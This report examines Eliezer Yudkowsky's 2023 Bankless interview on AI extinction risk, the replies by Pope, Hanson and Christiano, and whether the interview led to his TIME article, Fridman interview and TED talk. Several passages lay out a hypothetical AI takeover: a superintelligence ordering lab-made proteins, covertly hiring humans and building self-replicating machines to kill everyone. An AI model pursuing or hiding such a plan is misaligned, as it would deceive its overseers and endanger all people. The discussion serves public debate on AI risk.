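# Eliezer Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless and the media appearances that followed

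## What Yudkowsky said on Bankless

On 20 February 2023, Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast and media company, released an interview with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky titled "We're All Gonna Die". Yudkowsky said that AI companies were on course to build a machine that would kill every human being, and that he could see almost no way to prevent it. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, were shaken. Within two months Yudkowsky had also written an article for TIME magazine, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast and spoken at the TED conference. This report examines whether the Bankless interview led to those three appearances.

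Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He also started LessWrong, a web forum where people argued about AI risk for years before most of the public had heard of it. By 2023 he had spent about twenty years on the problem and was on sabbatical.

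ChatGPT was less than three months old, and Adams said that about 100 million people had already tried it. According to Bankless' episode page, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), the hosts had simply "wanted to do an episode on AI". Bankless is a cryptocurrency show, and Yudkowsky already had ties to that field. Adams named Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among MIRI's past donors, and Yudkowsky ended the interview by thanking the crypto community for its support.

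### From ChatGPT to superintelligence

Adams began by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky answered "Zero", according to Bankless' *Full Transcript*. He said users kept finding new prompts (the instructions they type in) that got better work out of the program, but each discovery improved its work only a little, and taking over the world would require a very large improvement. ChatGPT also sometimes failed at predicting the next line a human would write, the task its training had focused on most. He took that as a sign that the missing abilities were not there to be found.

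Yudkowsky said the leap had come earlier, with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was the commercial version. He hoped the technology would stall at this generation or the next. He said it suited jobs where being right 80 percent of the time is good enough, but not those that require 99.999 percent accuracy. He wished for a ten-year "AI winter", or slump in the field, but did not predict one. He said investors would waste most of their money, as they do everywhere, but that 1 percent of $10 billion could still accomplish something.

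Yudkowsky feared superintelligence, an AI that beats any human, and human civilization as a whole, at every mental task. He explained it to an audience of investors through market prices. The efficient market hypothesis holds that a price already contains the information an ordinary trader has. Yudkowsky said this is false if taken literally, but that even an arrogant person with a realistic view of their own record should expect to know better than the market on about one price in a million. Anyone who knew better than the market on a tenth of all prices could double their money every day, and nobody does. A price can therefore be wrong without a trader being able to improve on it.

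The chess program Stockfish has the same property for actions. Its moves may not be perfect, but any move a human picks instead will be worse. A superintelligence would have the same advantage over all of humanity, on every question and every choice.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Hoffman's suggestion that nobody can know what lies beyond such a machine, and the rest of his argument depends on this point. He again used chess to explain it. People can predict that Stockfish will win even though they can't predict its next move, since anyone who could would play at least as well as Stockfish. In the same way, he did not claim to know what a superintelligence would do, only that it would steer towards a world that scores well by its own values. If those values leave people out, he argued, then people and their farms are using up material that it could put to better use. It would not hate anyone,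 he said, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". On this argument, expecting everyone to survive is like expecting Stockfish to blunder into a lost position.

Yudkowsky described one way an AI might kill everyone. The AI emails an order to a laboratory that makes proteins, then pays some gullible person to mix what arrives in the post. The mixture builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in the air, and a few days later everyone on Earth drops dead in the same second. Yudkowsky offered this as the best plan he could think of, and said that a smarter mind might find a better one. His argument requires only that some such route exist, which makes it hard to refute by disputing the biology and equally hard to check.

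### Condoms, ice cream and a strawberry

Yudkowsky said the machine's values would leave people out because nobody knows how to put chosen values into it. His evidence was human evolution. Over millions of generations, natural selection favored one thing, getting more copies of one's genes into the next generation. Yet the humans it produced didn't know what genes were until scientists discovered them, and they use condoms. If humans had acquired that criterion as a goal, he said, the thought of a condom would revolt them and men would fight for the chance to donate to sperm banks. Instead, they acquired a set of drives that led to children in the ancestral environment but lead to other outcomes in the modern one.

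The same point applies to food. People evolved to want sugar, fat and salt, which for most of history meant eating honey, fruit and gazelles they had killed. Then somebody invented ice cream, which fits human taste buds better than anything in the environment that shaped them.

Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers to reduce the system's errors. Yudkowsky expected it to do no better than natural selection and possibly worse. He said a system trained hard to predict humans might end up liking little human-like things that are easier to predict than people, but called this a "very unreliable wild guess". He also said he did not really think this line of technology would end the world, then added "but maybe it does, in like GPT-7".

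Yudkowsky's weaker claim in this passage is that no law guarantees a mind will want what its training selected for, and a single counterexample is enough to establish that. He also made the much stronger claim that a mismatch is the obvious thing to expect with AI. One case, from a process quite unlike gradient descent, is weak evidence for a claim about what usually happens.

Adams asked why it should be so hard to give an AI even basic morality. Yudkowsky replied that the trouble starts well before morality, with tasks that don't require anyone to settle what is good. His example was asking an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Making the copy takes biotechnology or nanotechnology that does not exist yet, so the AI must be clever enough to invent it, and an AI that clever is already dangerous. In his view, nobody could align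 a system on even this task.

### No second try

Yudkowsky said that other sciences had started out overconfident and recovered, and gave AI itself as an example. The researchers who planned the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in the mid-1950s thought that ten people could make substantial progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to understand language. It took about seventy years. Given fifty years and unlimited retries, he said, humanity could work out alignment too, but the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill the people who would have learned from it. When Adams asked whether good AIs could fight the bad ones, Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to make a good one, and that the first very powerful one will kill everybody before anybody learns.

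Yudkowsky compared building AI to building nuclear weapons. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and were right to go ahead. He then asked listeners to suppose that nuclear weapons could be made from a billion tons of laundry detergent, and that these weapons produced gold until they grew large enough to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate that size, and several of the chief executives running the projects make fun of the idea. The detergent stands for ingredients that are widespread and loosely controlled, and the gold stands for profit. Hoffman thought the danger was everyone using ChatGPT too much. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people can run a finished model any number of times and that the risk comes from laboratories building bigger ones. He had little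 faith that governments would stop them.

### The forecasts in December 2026

Late in the interview, Adams asked how long they had. "How the hell would I know?" said Yudkowsky, and recalled that two years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, he had said chain reactions were fifty years away. Yudkowsky then said, "It could be three years. It could be 15 years." He added that it could be 16 with the AI winter he was hoping for, and that he was "not really seeing 50 without some kind of giant civilizational catastrophe".

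Yudkowsky's range of three to fifteen years runs from February 2026 to February 2038. Superintelligence has not arrived, but the forecast could still be right, since three years was the near end of the range and he attached no probability to it. As he expected, the hoped-for stall in the technology has not happened.

Current forecasts fall on both sides of Yudkowsky's far limit of fifteen years. On Bankless he named Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training AI from human feedback, as his main technical critic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and that Ege Erdil's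 median date for full automation is 2040, two years past Yudkowsky's limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects several forecasts revised in November 2026 and notes that there are still many skeptics. These forecasts all concern when powerful AI arrives, whereas Yudkowsky was answering a question about when everyone dies. He thought the two dates were close together.

MIRI has since widened the range a little. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who include Yudkowsky, restate the case in *The Problem*. They do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

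His other forecast was that "superintelligence will kill everyone before non-superintelligent AIs have killed one million people." Adams had asked whether people would see the disaster coming, and Yudkowsky was answering that they would not. He reasoned from the board game Go. Programs became competitive with professionals, a year later they were beating the world champion, and a year after that a new system, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself without any human games. If AI in general passes through the human range that fast, it will spend little time able to kill a million people but not everyone. As of December 2026 neither has happened, so the forecast is untested. It would be proved wrong if weaker AIs killed a million people first.

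### Pope's objections

The most detailed published reply, Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), appeared on LessWrong the next month. It addressed the podcast's claims one by one, in order. Pope, an alignment researcher, put the chance of doom at around 5 percent.

Pope's longest objection concerns evolution. He argues that every learning system has three levels. The top level is the instructions that set up the learning, such as an AI's training code or a person's genome. The middle level is what the learner has picked up, stored in an AI's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the connections between a person's brain cells. The bottom level is the temporary activity the system uses to handle its current situation. Gradient descent works directly on the middle level, while natural selection works almost entirely on the top one,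 and each generation has to learn most things afresh.

In Yudkowsky's ice cream example, the ancestral environment is training and the modern world is where the trained result goes wrong. Pope instead sees two separate training runs. People alive today learned in the modern world, where they ate ice cream, the reward circuits in their brains fired, and they came to want more of it. The lesson he draws is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not make them want it, whereas an AI in training will presumably have some concept of human values.

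Pope seems right about the mechanism, which makes the analogy much weaker. His remedy, though, assumes that whoever gives out the rewards can tell which actions are bad. He concedes that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know. Weakening the analogy also removes a reason for pessimism without giving a reason for optimism. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* makes a similar point about Pope's follow-up essay, which won first prize in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. In that essay, Pope argues that human evolution doesn't support anyone's case about AI, including his own.

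Yudkowsky first responded in the comments that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would answer an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience instead of *AGI Ruin*, his written list of reasons from 2022. Pope replied that he had already answered the list's sixteenth item, the evolution argument, in a post seven months earlier.

Yudkowsky did reply to the argument Pope chose as his strongest, which was about self-improvement. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that the Go programs, unlike people over a lifetime, did not get smarter as they ran, which implied that a system that did could advance even faster. Pope had objected that models plainly do get smarter as they train. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had "completely misunderstood" him, and that he meant a finished model does not improve each time somebody uses it. Pope added the correction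 to his post but still disagreed. He wrote that developers separate learning from use largely by choice, and that the systems that do learn continuously are not massively more efficient with data. He also thought Go was a poor guide to general intelligence because, unlike scientific research, it has an exact rule for who won, so a program can generate endless practice for itself.

Pope and Yudkowsky are partly addressing different problems with the strawberry example. Pope says that no upbringing could produce a person who cares only about duplicating a strawberry, and that developers can most easily align a model to behavior they have many examples of. Plenty of text shows people acting decently, but none shows anyone copying fruit cell by cell. So he would first train a generally helpful AI and then ask it to duplicate the strawberry. But Yudkowsky asked for an AI that could do one powerful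 task without causing a catastrophe, not one with a single desire. They disagree about whether Pope's helpful AI would stay helpful at that level of power.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis, as summarized in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is the one from the podcast, that life on Earth ends if the AI companies succeed. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the familiar complaint that the book relies on parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. Erdil, a forecaster, also debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, and one point they could not settle was how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

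## How the hosts reacted, and the live question session

Adams and Hoffman recorded their introduction after the interview, so listeners heard the hosts' reactions first. In the transcript of the Bankless episode, Adams tells listeners not to go on unless they are ready for an "existential crisis", and adds, "I'm leaving this episode shaken." He wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims but admitted that he didn't know enough to try. He said he appreciated the honesty the way a patient might appreciate hearing from a doctor that an illness is terminal. He also found fault with the interviewing, saying he had sometimes asked several questions at once and had not expected such frank and dire answers.

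Hoffman took it more calmly. He said he hears this kind of thing, thinks "whatever" and goes about his life, and he told Adams, "I didn't expect this to hit you so hard." Adams, half joking, asked him for counseling. A listener later suggested that Adams took it harder because he has children and Hoffman doesn't. But in its show notes, Bankless described a conversation that "sent us into an existential crisis", and by April Adams was telling a guest that Hoffman had had one too.

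The hosts had planned to finish with a segment on crypto, the metaverse and AI. They dropped it late in the interview, after Yudkowsky said he felt burned out and might not have the stamina to fight very hard. Adams said the segment now felt pointless. One of the planned questions was whether crypto developers were building a system of money and property rights that AIs could later use against people. Adams answered it himself, saying that they probably were and that it would make no difference. He asked instead what a listener in their twenties should do, and Yudkowsky said he had no really good answers.

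Adams then remarked that Yudkowsky sounded more dire than he had on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. Yudkowsky replied with a story about a 2015 conference on AI risk that Elon Musk had attended. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people would finally act, but the result was OpenAI, whose original plan to share its technology openly struck him as close to the worst possible response. He said he did his crying late at night back then. Since that time, he said, he had run out of other sources of hope, and AI had become powerful enough that he could say what he had long been thinking without baffling people.

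Yudkowsky had no concrete hopes for the episode. He mostly expected it to do more harm than good by attracting people with clever ideas that would not work, but said he might as well go on the podcast "as an experiment". He gave no sign of planning a media campaign.

By the end, Adams compared himself to the news anchor in the film *Don't Look Up*, who doesn't know what to say to the scientist. Hoffman said he'd had nothing to say for a while. When Adams read out the show's legal disclaimer, which warns that crypto is risky and that listeners could lose everything, Hoffman said, "Apparently not as risky as AI, though."

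### The debrief and a doubtful quotation

After each episode the hosts record a debrief, which normally goes only to paying members. They released this one to everybody on 21 February. The description of Bankless' 31-minute *DEBRIEF* (2023) includes the line "This one was so good, we had to share." Bankless also turned the interview into a "collectible", a digital item that people can buy and trade on Ethereum, and issued 100 of them. In the sales listing, Bankless (2023) promised 10 percent of the proceeds to MIRI and summed up Yudkowsky's view as "Humanity is doomed." Yudkowsky had been slightly less final when Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost. He said that he would not keep fighting if he had literally none, and that he might be wrong in some way that made the problem much easier.

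Retellings often give the hosts' reaction as "not the episode we expected". This is best treated as a paraphrase, because the words do not appear in the interview transcript, the show notes, the collectible's listing or the debrief's description. The closest line in the transcript is Adams's "We accidentally waded into the deep end of the pool here." The paraphrase is fair, since Adams later said that the hosts had expected to discuss AI safety and then tie it to crypto.

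According to Bankless's transcript of its April episode with Robin Hanson, Adams recalled that Yudkowsky had basically told people to spend time with their loved ones, and insisted that this was no exaggeration. The transcript of the Yudkowsky interview contains no such advice.

### The question session

After the hosts stopped recording, Yudkowsky offered to come back. In the introduction, Adams asked listeners to tweet or post on the chat service Discord if they wanted a follow-up, and he raised the idea of a joint episode with Buterin. The follow-up was held on Twitter's live audio service, Twitter Spaces. A transcript was on LessWrong by 28 February, so the session took place within eight days of the interview's release.

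That first transcript was a listener's correction of an automatic one, and it still had many errors. Rob Bensinger of MIRI then posted a cleaner version, leaving out about fifteen minutes of Bankless business at the start. The audio skips in places, so even this version has a few marked gaps and guesses. In one answer, Yudkowsky says AI companies could spend some multiple of their current safety budget and still not reach 10 percent of what they need to do. The multiple is probably ten, but the recording is unclear. None of the gaps removes a step from the arguments below.

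One listener thought Yudkowsky's disaster scenario had a major flaw, because the AI would need people to carry out its plan. The listener asked how a program with no body could use anyone's atoms. Yudkowsky agreed that hiring humans would probably be the fastest way to start. He asked the audience to imagine a civilization of a billion John von Neumanns (von Neumann was a great twentieth-century mathematician), connected to the internet and thinking 10,000 times faster than humans. They would find human hands "glacially slow" and would use them only to build microscopic factories, after which they would no longer need people. They would not have to announce any of this. He referred listeners to Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* for the engineering.

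Hoffman objected that this depended on technology that does not exist. Yudkowsky said it depended on the AI being able to invent the technology, much as humans went beyond making clever use of the grass and trees around them. But inventing things has always involved a lot of slow laboratory work. His answer assumes that a fast enough mind could skip most of that work, and that nobody would notice while the AI still needed help.

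Another listener asked why the AI would not just leave Earth for somewhere more interesting, which the hosts had also wondered about in the debrief. Yudkowsky said that it could if it wanted to, but that using up the readily available energy on Earth's surface on its way out would let it colonize the universe slightly earlier. Only an AI that cared at least a tiny bit about people would give that up. He argued that making an AI care a tiny bit is no easier than making it care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer runs it for only a tiny fraction of the time.

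Adams pointed out that humans mostly ignore other animals and don't set out to kill them all. Yudkowsky replied that people keep cows because cows can turn grass into meat and nobody yet knows how to design a better cow from scratch. He expected a superintelligence to design better than natural selection does, and so to have no such reason to keep humans. Some people also care about cows for their own sake, which he attributed to particular details of human evolution that would not arise in an AI by chance.

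The Windows comparison is less convincing than the cow example. It likens concern for people to a finished product that somebody has to write in full. If training can leave an AI with faint or patchy concern that nobody deliberately put there, a little concern could be much easier to get than a lot, and Yudkowsky says a little would be enough.

Adams then raised the charge of "doomerism". Critics were saying that every generation thinks it is the last, and that this was just the latest scare after nuclear war and pandemics. Yudkowsky granted that someone who knew only that people had said both nuclear weapons and AI would destroy the world could not tell the two apart. He suggested that such a person use a rule from the mathematician Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen next time. With one earlier prediction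 of doom, which failed, that is (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three. More failed predictions lower the figure.

Yudkowsky argued that this is a poor way to learn about the world. People can learn whether nuclear weapons will end civilization only by studying the weapons and the incentives around them. Nobody profits from setting off a few, because everybody knows that many more would follow. AI's makers, he said, profit at every step until the last one. He is right that past false alarms are little evidence about a new machine, and that anyone alive to check predictions of extinction will find only failed ones. But his answer doesn't much help someone in Adams's position, who can't judge the technical case and has to rely mostly on who is making it.

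Hoffman relayed a more hopeful idea from the Bankless Discord. AIs learn from data produced by humans, which has human values embedded in it, so perhaps they will pick up those values. Yudkowsky called this "a distant glimmer of hope". He said an AI that predicts people well probably does understand something about them, and researchers might be able to find human values somewhere in that knowledge. But he thought morality would be hard to locate because it is not a separate, labeled part of what makes people predictable. Even if researchers located it, he saw no obvious way to make the AI plan according to it. He would rather start with something much simpler, such as the strawberry task.

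Before Pope's reply appeared, Yudkowsky had accepted that a trained AI would have some grasp of human values, but he doubted that anyone could make the AI act on those values.

Hoffman said he could try other arguments, but he would start to feel as if he were in the bargaining phase of death. Adams closed by asking Yudkowsky to suppose humanity was still flourishing in a hundred years and to explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky said somebody would have solved alignment. He pictured "beings of light having lots of fun", perhaps with the Earth cleared of humans and kept as a park. Adams thanked him for ending with some hope.

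### Second opinions

During the interview, Adams had also compared Yudkowsky's view to a medical diagnosis and asked who else could give an opinion. Yudkowsky first named Christiano, his main technical critic. He added Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had worked with Christiano and might explain Christiano's ideas better than he could. He also suggested the journalist Kelsey Piper, for her skill at explaining, and the economist Robin Hanson, who had been arguing with him about AI for over a decade.

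Bankless invited Hanson first. It released his episode to paying members on 15 April as *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), and to everyone on 17 April under a blunter title, *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). Bankless released Christiano's interview, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), to members on 22 April and to everyone two days later. In the newsletter announcing it, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman called it the show's third conversation on alignment, so neither Cotra nor Piper had been on by then. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, was a later guest.

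Adams said the Yudkowsky interview was the reason for these episodes. At the start of the Hanson episode, he told listeners that he had found the interview hard to process and that he and Hoffman "knew we had to have some follow-up episodes". The show's opening line in February was about exploring internet money and internet finance, and by April it included "and also AI". The hosts asked Hanson about the open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called in March for a six-month pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4, so they must have recorded his episode a month or more after Yudkowsky's came out.

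Hanson's main objection was that Yudkowsky's scenario needs many assumptions, each of them unlikely. In that scenario, one AI among many finds a way to improve itself that beats its rivals' methods. The method works on almost every kind of task and keeps working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude of improvement. Its owners don't notice, although at the start they could have stopped it with the help of thousands of other AIs. It turns from a tool into an agent with plans of its own, and its goals change until they have nothing to do with people. Hanson expected a world of many competing AIs instead, most of them doing narrow jobs. Humans might end up like retirees, living on their savings while machines did the work. He said that workers could kill today's retirees and take their property, but don't because that would wreck the institutions that keep the peace among everyone else. He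 opposed a pause in AI development, which he thought would stretch into decades, and he believed fear had held back nuclear power in the same way.

Hanson's view was not entirely comforting, because he also said that humanity's descendants, including artificial ones, might come to have very different values from ours, and that people could lose out to machines the way horses lost out to cars. He had not heard the Yudkowsky episode and was responding to the position he knew from their old debate. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had said that if the first system did not improve fast enough to kill everyone, the laboratories would build another that did, so his argument there depends less on any one system improving that fast. The retirement argument also has a gap, since AIs could keep the peace among themselves under laws that excluded humans. One of the hosts came close to this point when he suggested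 that robots would be an easy enemy for people to unite against. Hanson thought a war between humans and robots was much more likely than a takeover by one AI, but said that political alliances shift too easily for anyone to know that humans and robots would end up on opposite sides.

Christiano agreed with much more of Yudkowsky's case. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the hosts there was "maybe a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" in which many or most humans die. He put the overall chance of doom shortly after AI reached human level nearer 50-50. When the hosts brought up Yudkowsky's scenario, he said his view was slightly less extreme and described a more gradual acceleration, according to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. He thought disaster was most likely to come after people had deployed AI everywhere, when anyone could see that the systems could kill everybody if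 they tried. Bankless (2023) used that passage for the artwork of the episode's collectible. Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano therefore expected some warning, and time to work on the problem with real systems. Soon afterwards he published a more detailed breakdown, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into charts. In it he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, including 15 percent for takeover by systems that humans build.

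The hosts had gone looking for reassurance. The listing for the Christiano collectible reads, "We're on a mission to calm our fears on AI." Hoffman, who had been the calm one in February, was not reassured. In his newsletter he took the 10 to 20 percent as a reason to sound the alarm, told readers "This is not a drill", and asked them to spread the word.

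## From the podcast to TIME, Lex Fridman and TED

The case that the Bankless interview led to Yudkowsky's other appearances rests on their order. None of Yudkowsky, the Bankless hosts, TIME, Fridman or TED is known to have said so. Adams credited the interview with changing Bankless's own schedule and made no claim about anyone else's. MIRI lists the appearances month by month, with Bankless as the earliest, and doesn't suggest that one led to the next.

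One LessWrong reader guessed that the Fridman interview would bring more newcomers to the forum than Bankless or the TIME article, given the size of Fridman's audience. Another was glad to see Yudkowsky on "a real media blitz tour" after Dwarkesh Patel released his own interview with him in April. Neither reader said how the invitations came about.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Days after the interview |
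|---|---|---|
| Bankless releases the interview | 20 February | 0 |
| Fridman says on air that he will interview Yudkowsky | about 20 March | 28 |
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause | 22 March (date on the letter) | 30 |
| TIME publishes Yudkowsky's article | 29 March | 37 |
| Fridman releases his interview | 30 March | 38 |
| Patel records his interview | 30 March | 38 |
| Patel releases his interview | April | 40 or more |
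| TED invites Yudkowsky | 14 April | 53 |
| Yudkowsky speaks at TED | about 18 April | 57 |
| A TEDx channel posts the talk early | by 7 May | 76 |
| TED releases the talk itself | July | more than 130 |

### What Yudkowsky asked for in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote the TIME article in reply to the open letter, which he had not signed because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote that more than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the abilities of current systems, and that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone. The time spent on one problem is a poor guide to how long another will take, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the thirty-year figure, since a six-month pause would leave most of the work undone even if it took only five years.

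He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He would consider one exemption, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and without text from the internet, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

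The disputed passage is about enforcing the moratorium. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of one to reduce the risk from large training runs.

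He was therefore proposing military action by states, not violence by individuals, and he did not call for a nuclear attack. But he accepted a higher risk of nuclear war, possibly with a country that had never agreed to the ban. Accepting that risk is reasonable if a large enough training run would kill everyone, but it looks reckless to someone who puts the danger at 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people still comes to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of safety research, but a full nuclear exchange could kill far more. Some readers also objected that during a thirty-year ban, many people would die from aging and disease whose deaths advanced AI might have prevented.

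### What had changed since February

On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that "anybody who's hoping for a political solution" had not understood the technical problem, but five weeks later he called for political action on a huge scale.

Much of the TIME proposal was already in the Bankless interview, so the reversal is smaller than it looks. Hoffman had asked Yudkowsky what he would do with "God mode" over AI for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters and put the best researchers on an island to look for a different kind of AI. Later he tried to picture a world that survived, with a worldwide ban that held even against North Korea and a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. "How did we get there from here?" he asked, explaining why he had so little hope. The enforcement he described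 was harsher than anything he later proposed in TIME. He also doubted that educating the public would help much. Perhaps 10 percent of people could understand the danger, he said, "But then what do they do?"

By the end of March, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about whether it was worth asking governments to stop AI development. Patel interviewed him the day after the article came out and first asked what its goal was, since governments probably wouldn't sign such a treaty. Yudkowsky said he had thought the same until his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to stopping. He had assumed the idea had no popular support, but told Patel, "Maybe I assumed incorrectly." He said it seemed foolish and undignified not even to say what ought to be done, and that he had no cleverer purpose for the article. Nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested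 they understood the problem.

He had given the same reason in the article. Friends had told him that people hearing about the extinction risk for the first time said that maybe nobody should build such an AI, and this gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Both accounts are his own, given a day apart, so they don't confirm each other, but they show that his explanation was consistent at the time. He didn't mention Bankless in either.

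Patel worried that calling for a halt so early would look like crying wolf, and suggested saving the public's attention for something like GPT-6. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was calling the current systems dangerous, but that businesses might come to depend on the next model, which would make a halt harder both politically and technically. Algorithms would also keep improving under any cap on computing power, so a halt that began with a stronger system would leave less time before systems became dangerous. He admitted that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March, was in some ways beyond what he had expected from this kind of system, and he told Fridman much the same. This gave him a second reason for greater urgency, unrelated to the podcast.

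He still didn't think politics could solve the problem. Patel asked whether alignment would be solved if everyone waited a few years, and Yudkowsky said it would not. He hoped a halt would give people time to find ways to make humans smarter, which he thought had a chance of going right because it starts from minds that are already human. He called this a "Hail Mary pass" and said he still expected everyone to die.

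### Whether he was hearing from Bankless listeners

The friends' reports could have included reactions to the podcast. Adams and Hoffman were new to alignment, and Adams reacted much as the friends said outsiders did. During the interview he asked why countries couldn't agree to be very careful and restrict AI. In the question session he guessed that Yudkowsky would want OpenAI to "stop working on it altogether", so Yudkowsky had heard an outsider raise the idea of stopping a month before he wrote about it in TIME.

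His own account points away from the podcast, though. He described what friends had told him, not conversations of his own, and never said they were thinking of the podcast. He told Patel that the openness was outside the tech industry and outside California. Bankless's listeners were mostly interested in cryptocurrency, which puts them closer to the tech industry than to the general public. In most of the comments that the hosts passed on to him, listeners also gave reasons to think he was wrong.

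It isn't known whether Yudkowsky offered TIME the article or an editor asked for it. The open letter is enough to explain the timing, since it had put the idea of pausing AI development in the news and he had spent two decades working on AI risk. The Bankless interview probably had little to do with it, unless an editor at TIME had heard the episode.

### Fridman's plan came before the TIME article

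Lex Fridman hosts a podcast of very long interviews, many of them with people who work on AI. He announced his interview with Yudkowsky before the TIME article came out, while talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The article therefore probably didn't prompt the interview, although the two came out a day apart.

In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman brings up Yudkowsky's warning that AI will probably kill all humans and asks Altman to make the strongest case for it. Altman says there is some chance of it and that people need to take it seriously. He says some of Yudkowsky's work has significant logical flaws but recommends one blog post, probably *AGI Ruin*, on why alignment is so hard. Fridman replies that he will also have a conversation with Yudkowsky.

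Altman says in the same conversation that OpenAI had released GPT-4 "this week". Another transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman*, includes the remark "it's been six days", which puts the recording at about 20 March, two days before the date on the open letter and nine days before the TIME article. Fridman released the Altman interview on 25 March as *#367* (2023) and the Yudkowsky interview on 30 March as *#368* (2023). He must have recorded the Yudkowsky interview between about 20 and 30 March, but the exact day is unknown.

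The article therefore can't have given Fridman the idea. There is also no sign that the interview prompted the article, since Yudkowsky did not include Fridman among the reasons he gave for writing it.

Bankless is harder to rule out. The episode was four weeks old when Fridman spoke to Altman, and it had attracted enough attention that someone had posted a full transcript on LessWrong. Fridman could easily have heard it. But the outline and links on the Lex Fridman Podcast's page for *#368* mention neither Bankless nor the TIME article. The two works listed there are *AGI Ruin* and *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a book about evolution.

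Fridman had another reason to want Yudkowsky. He introduced the Altman episode by saying that conversations with "both optimists and cynics" were important at this moment in AI, and few people were more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, his next guest. Altman had also just taken the opposite view from Yudkowsky on the central question. He said the only way he knew to solve a problem like alignment was to keep trying things, learn early and limit the number of situations that people have to get right the first time. Yudkowsky had argued on Bankless that superintelligence is one of those situations. He was also available, since his sabbatical left him time for podcasts.

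The two men talked for more than three hours. Yudkowsky tried several times to get Fridman to imagine being shut in a box in a world of much slower aliens, and some listeners complained that Fridman kept changing the subject. One listener objected that the aliens biased the example, because an AI trained on human writing might see people as its own kind, and a fast human in a box surrounded by slow humans would probably not want to kill them. Yudkowsky had argued in the interview that a system can learn to predict what people write without becoming a person. That is true, but it doesn't show how alien the system would be.

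### A late invitation to TED

The TED invitation is the best documented of the three. Yudkowsky began his talk by saying that he had learned only on Friday that he needed to be there, so he had six minutes and no slides. The conference ran from 17 to 21 April, and he tweeted about the talk on the 18th, so that Friday was 14 April. MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson* reports that Anderson, the head of TED, told the audience that TED had invited Yudkowsky just days earlier to add a more urgent voice to the discussion.

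Anderson had built a session around AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened it by demonstrating unreleased ChatGPT tools, and Anderson told him, "It's amazing, but it's really scary." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, then called for an international body to regulate the technology. It makes sense that TED wanted somebody more alarmed than either of them, but this doesn't explain why Anderson picked Yudkowsky or where he had come across him.

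By 14 April the Bankless interview was nearly eight weeks old, while the TIME article and the Fridman interview had been out for about two. After the talk, the host said that some people in AI worried that Yudkowsky would advocate extreme responses, and asked whether he drew a line anywhere. That question also fits the article better than the podcast. It is only weak evidence of what led to the invitation, because anyone preparing to question Yudkowsky that week would have come across the article's passage on air strikes anyway.

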